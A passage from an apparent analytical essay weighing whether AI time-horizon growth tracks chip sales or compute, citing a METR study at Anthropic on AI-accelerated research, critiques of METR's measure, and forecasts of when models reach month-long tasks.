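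How companies use the chips can matter more. Whitfill and colleagues assume in one calculation that training takes a tenth of research compute. A developer that raised that share to a fifth in a year when its chips grew 2.5-fold could use five times as much compute for training. Worldwide sales also include chips that serve customers and chips bought by companies that don't train leading models. OpenAI's research compute kept growing at a roughly constant rate through 2025, by Whitfill and colleagues' estimate, while worldwide sales slowed. Sales also take time to affect released models, because buyers have to install the chips, train a model and release it.

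So the slowdown in chip sales shows that horizons don't follow worldwide sales from year to year. They may still follow the compute of the companies that build the models, and evidence from inside one of those companies is more useful for checking that.

METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with access to data on training, compute and unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in compute wasn't the cause, and attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research.

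If that is right, progress has neither kept a constant pace over time nor stayed proportional to compute. Both sides had allowed for this. The reader who favoured a straight line expected it to break if AI massively sped up research, and Whitfill and colleagues limited their model to the period when compute is the bottleneck. The result counts more against Sourbut, who expected a slowdown, at least for tasks that a program can check.

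The finding has weaknesses. METR used Anthropic's index of benchmark results, which isn't a time horizon and may exaggerate real improvement. The earlier period may have been unusually slow, and before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that anyone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. That argument is hard to maintain when the unreleased models are included.

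Naam looks at messier work in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how OpenAI uses AI internally. On real tasks there, the time horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This may be the limited transfer between kinds of work that Sourbut expects, since companies can train on endless automatically scored software problems but have fewer examples of open-ended research.

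Other critics object to METR's measure itself. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that a 50% success rate shows little about reliability, and that many recent gains probably came from tools such as code interpreters. If so, part of the trend has a cause that neither the date nor training compute captures. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that the human times come from a small, biased sample of people. The second objection is most serious for long tasks, because METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

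### Verdict on each check

| Check | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that could fail | Passes, for software tasks and a stated success rate | The long tasks needed to test it further are scarce |
| Same shape | Partly | An exponential fits well to early 2025, but the doubling time has shortened |
| Time or inputs | Undecided up to 2025, and neither alone fits 2026 | Compute grew steadily with time, then AI began to speed up research |
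| Shared mechanism | Not shown | Nobody has tied a falling share of failed subtasks to anything in chip making |
| Evidence other than the curve | Some for AI, none for the link with chips | Llama and Qwen support an effect of compute, and GPT-5's repeated attempts fit the subtask account |
| What carries over | An exponential in time as a first guess | The rate and its duration have to come from AI |

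Cheaper chips also help horizons grow, a connection that the similarity between the two curves tends to hide. Sourbut estimates that, without any unusual surge, training compute grows about fourfold a year, with better hardware contributing a factor of about 1.5. On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounts for about 29% of that growth. Under Whitfill and colleagues' model, horizons would grow about 29% more slowly if chips stopped improving while spending kept growing at the same pace.

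For the next year or two, it is reasonable to extend AI's own time-horizon trend. METR saw no major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. Going from 16 hours in May 2026 to a working month of 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings. At the three growth rates METR measured, AI would reach 50% success on one-month tasks in March 2028, July 2027 or March 2027. Allowing for the uncertainty in Mythos's horizon widens the range to between September 2026, which has already passed, and August 2028. The history of chips can't narrow this range, because the disagreement is over which of AI's growth rates will last and how long the hardest tasks take people.
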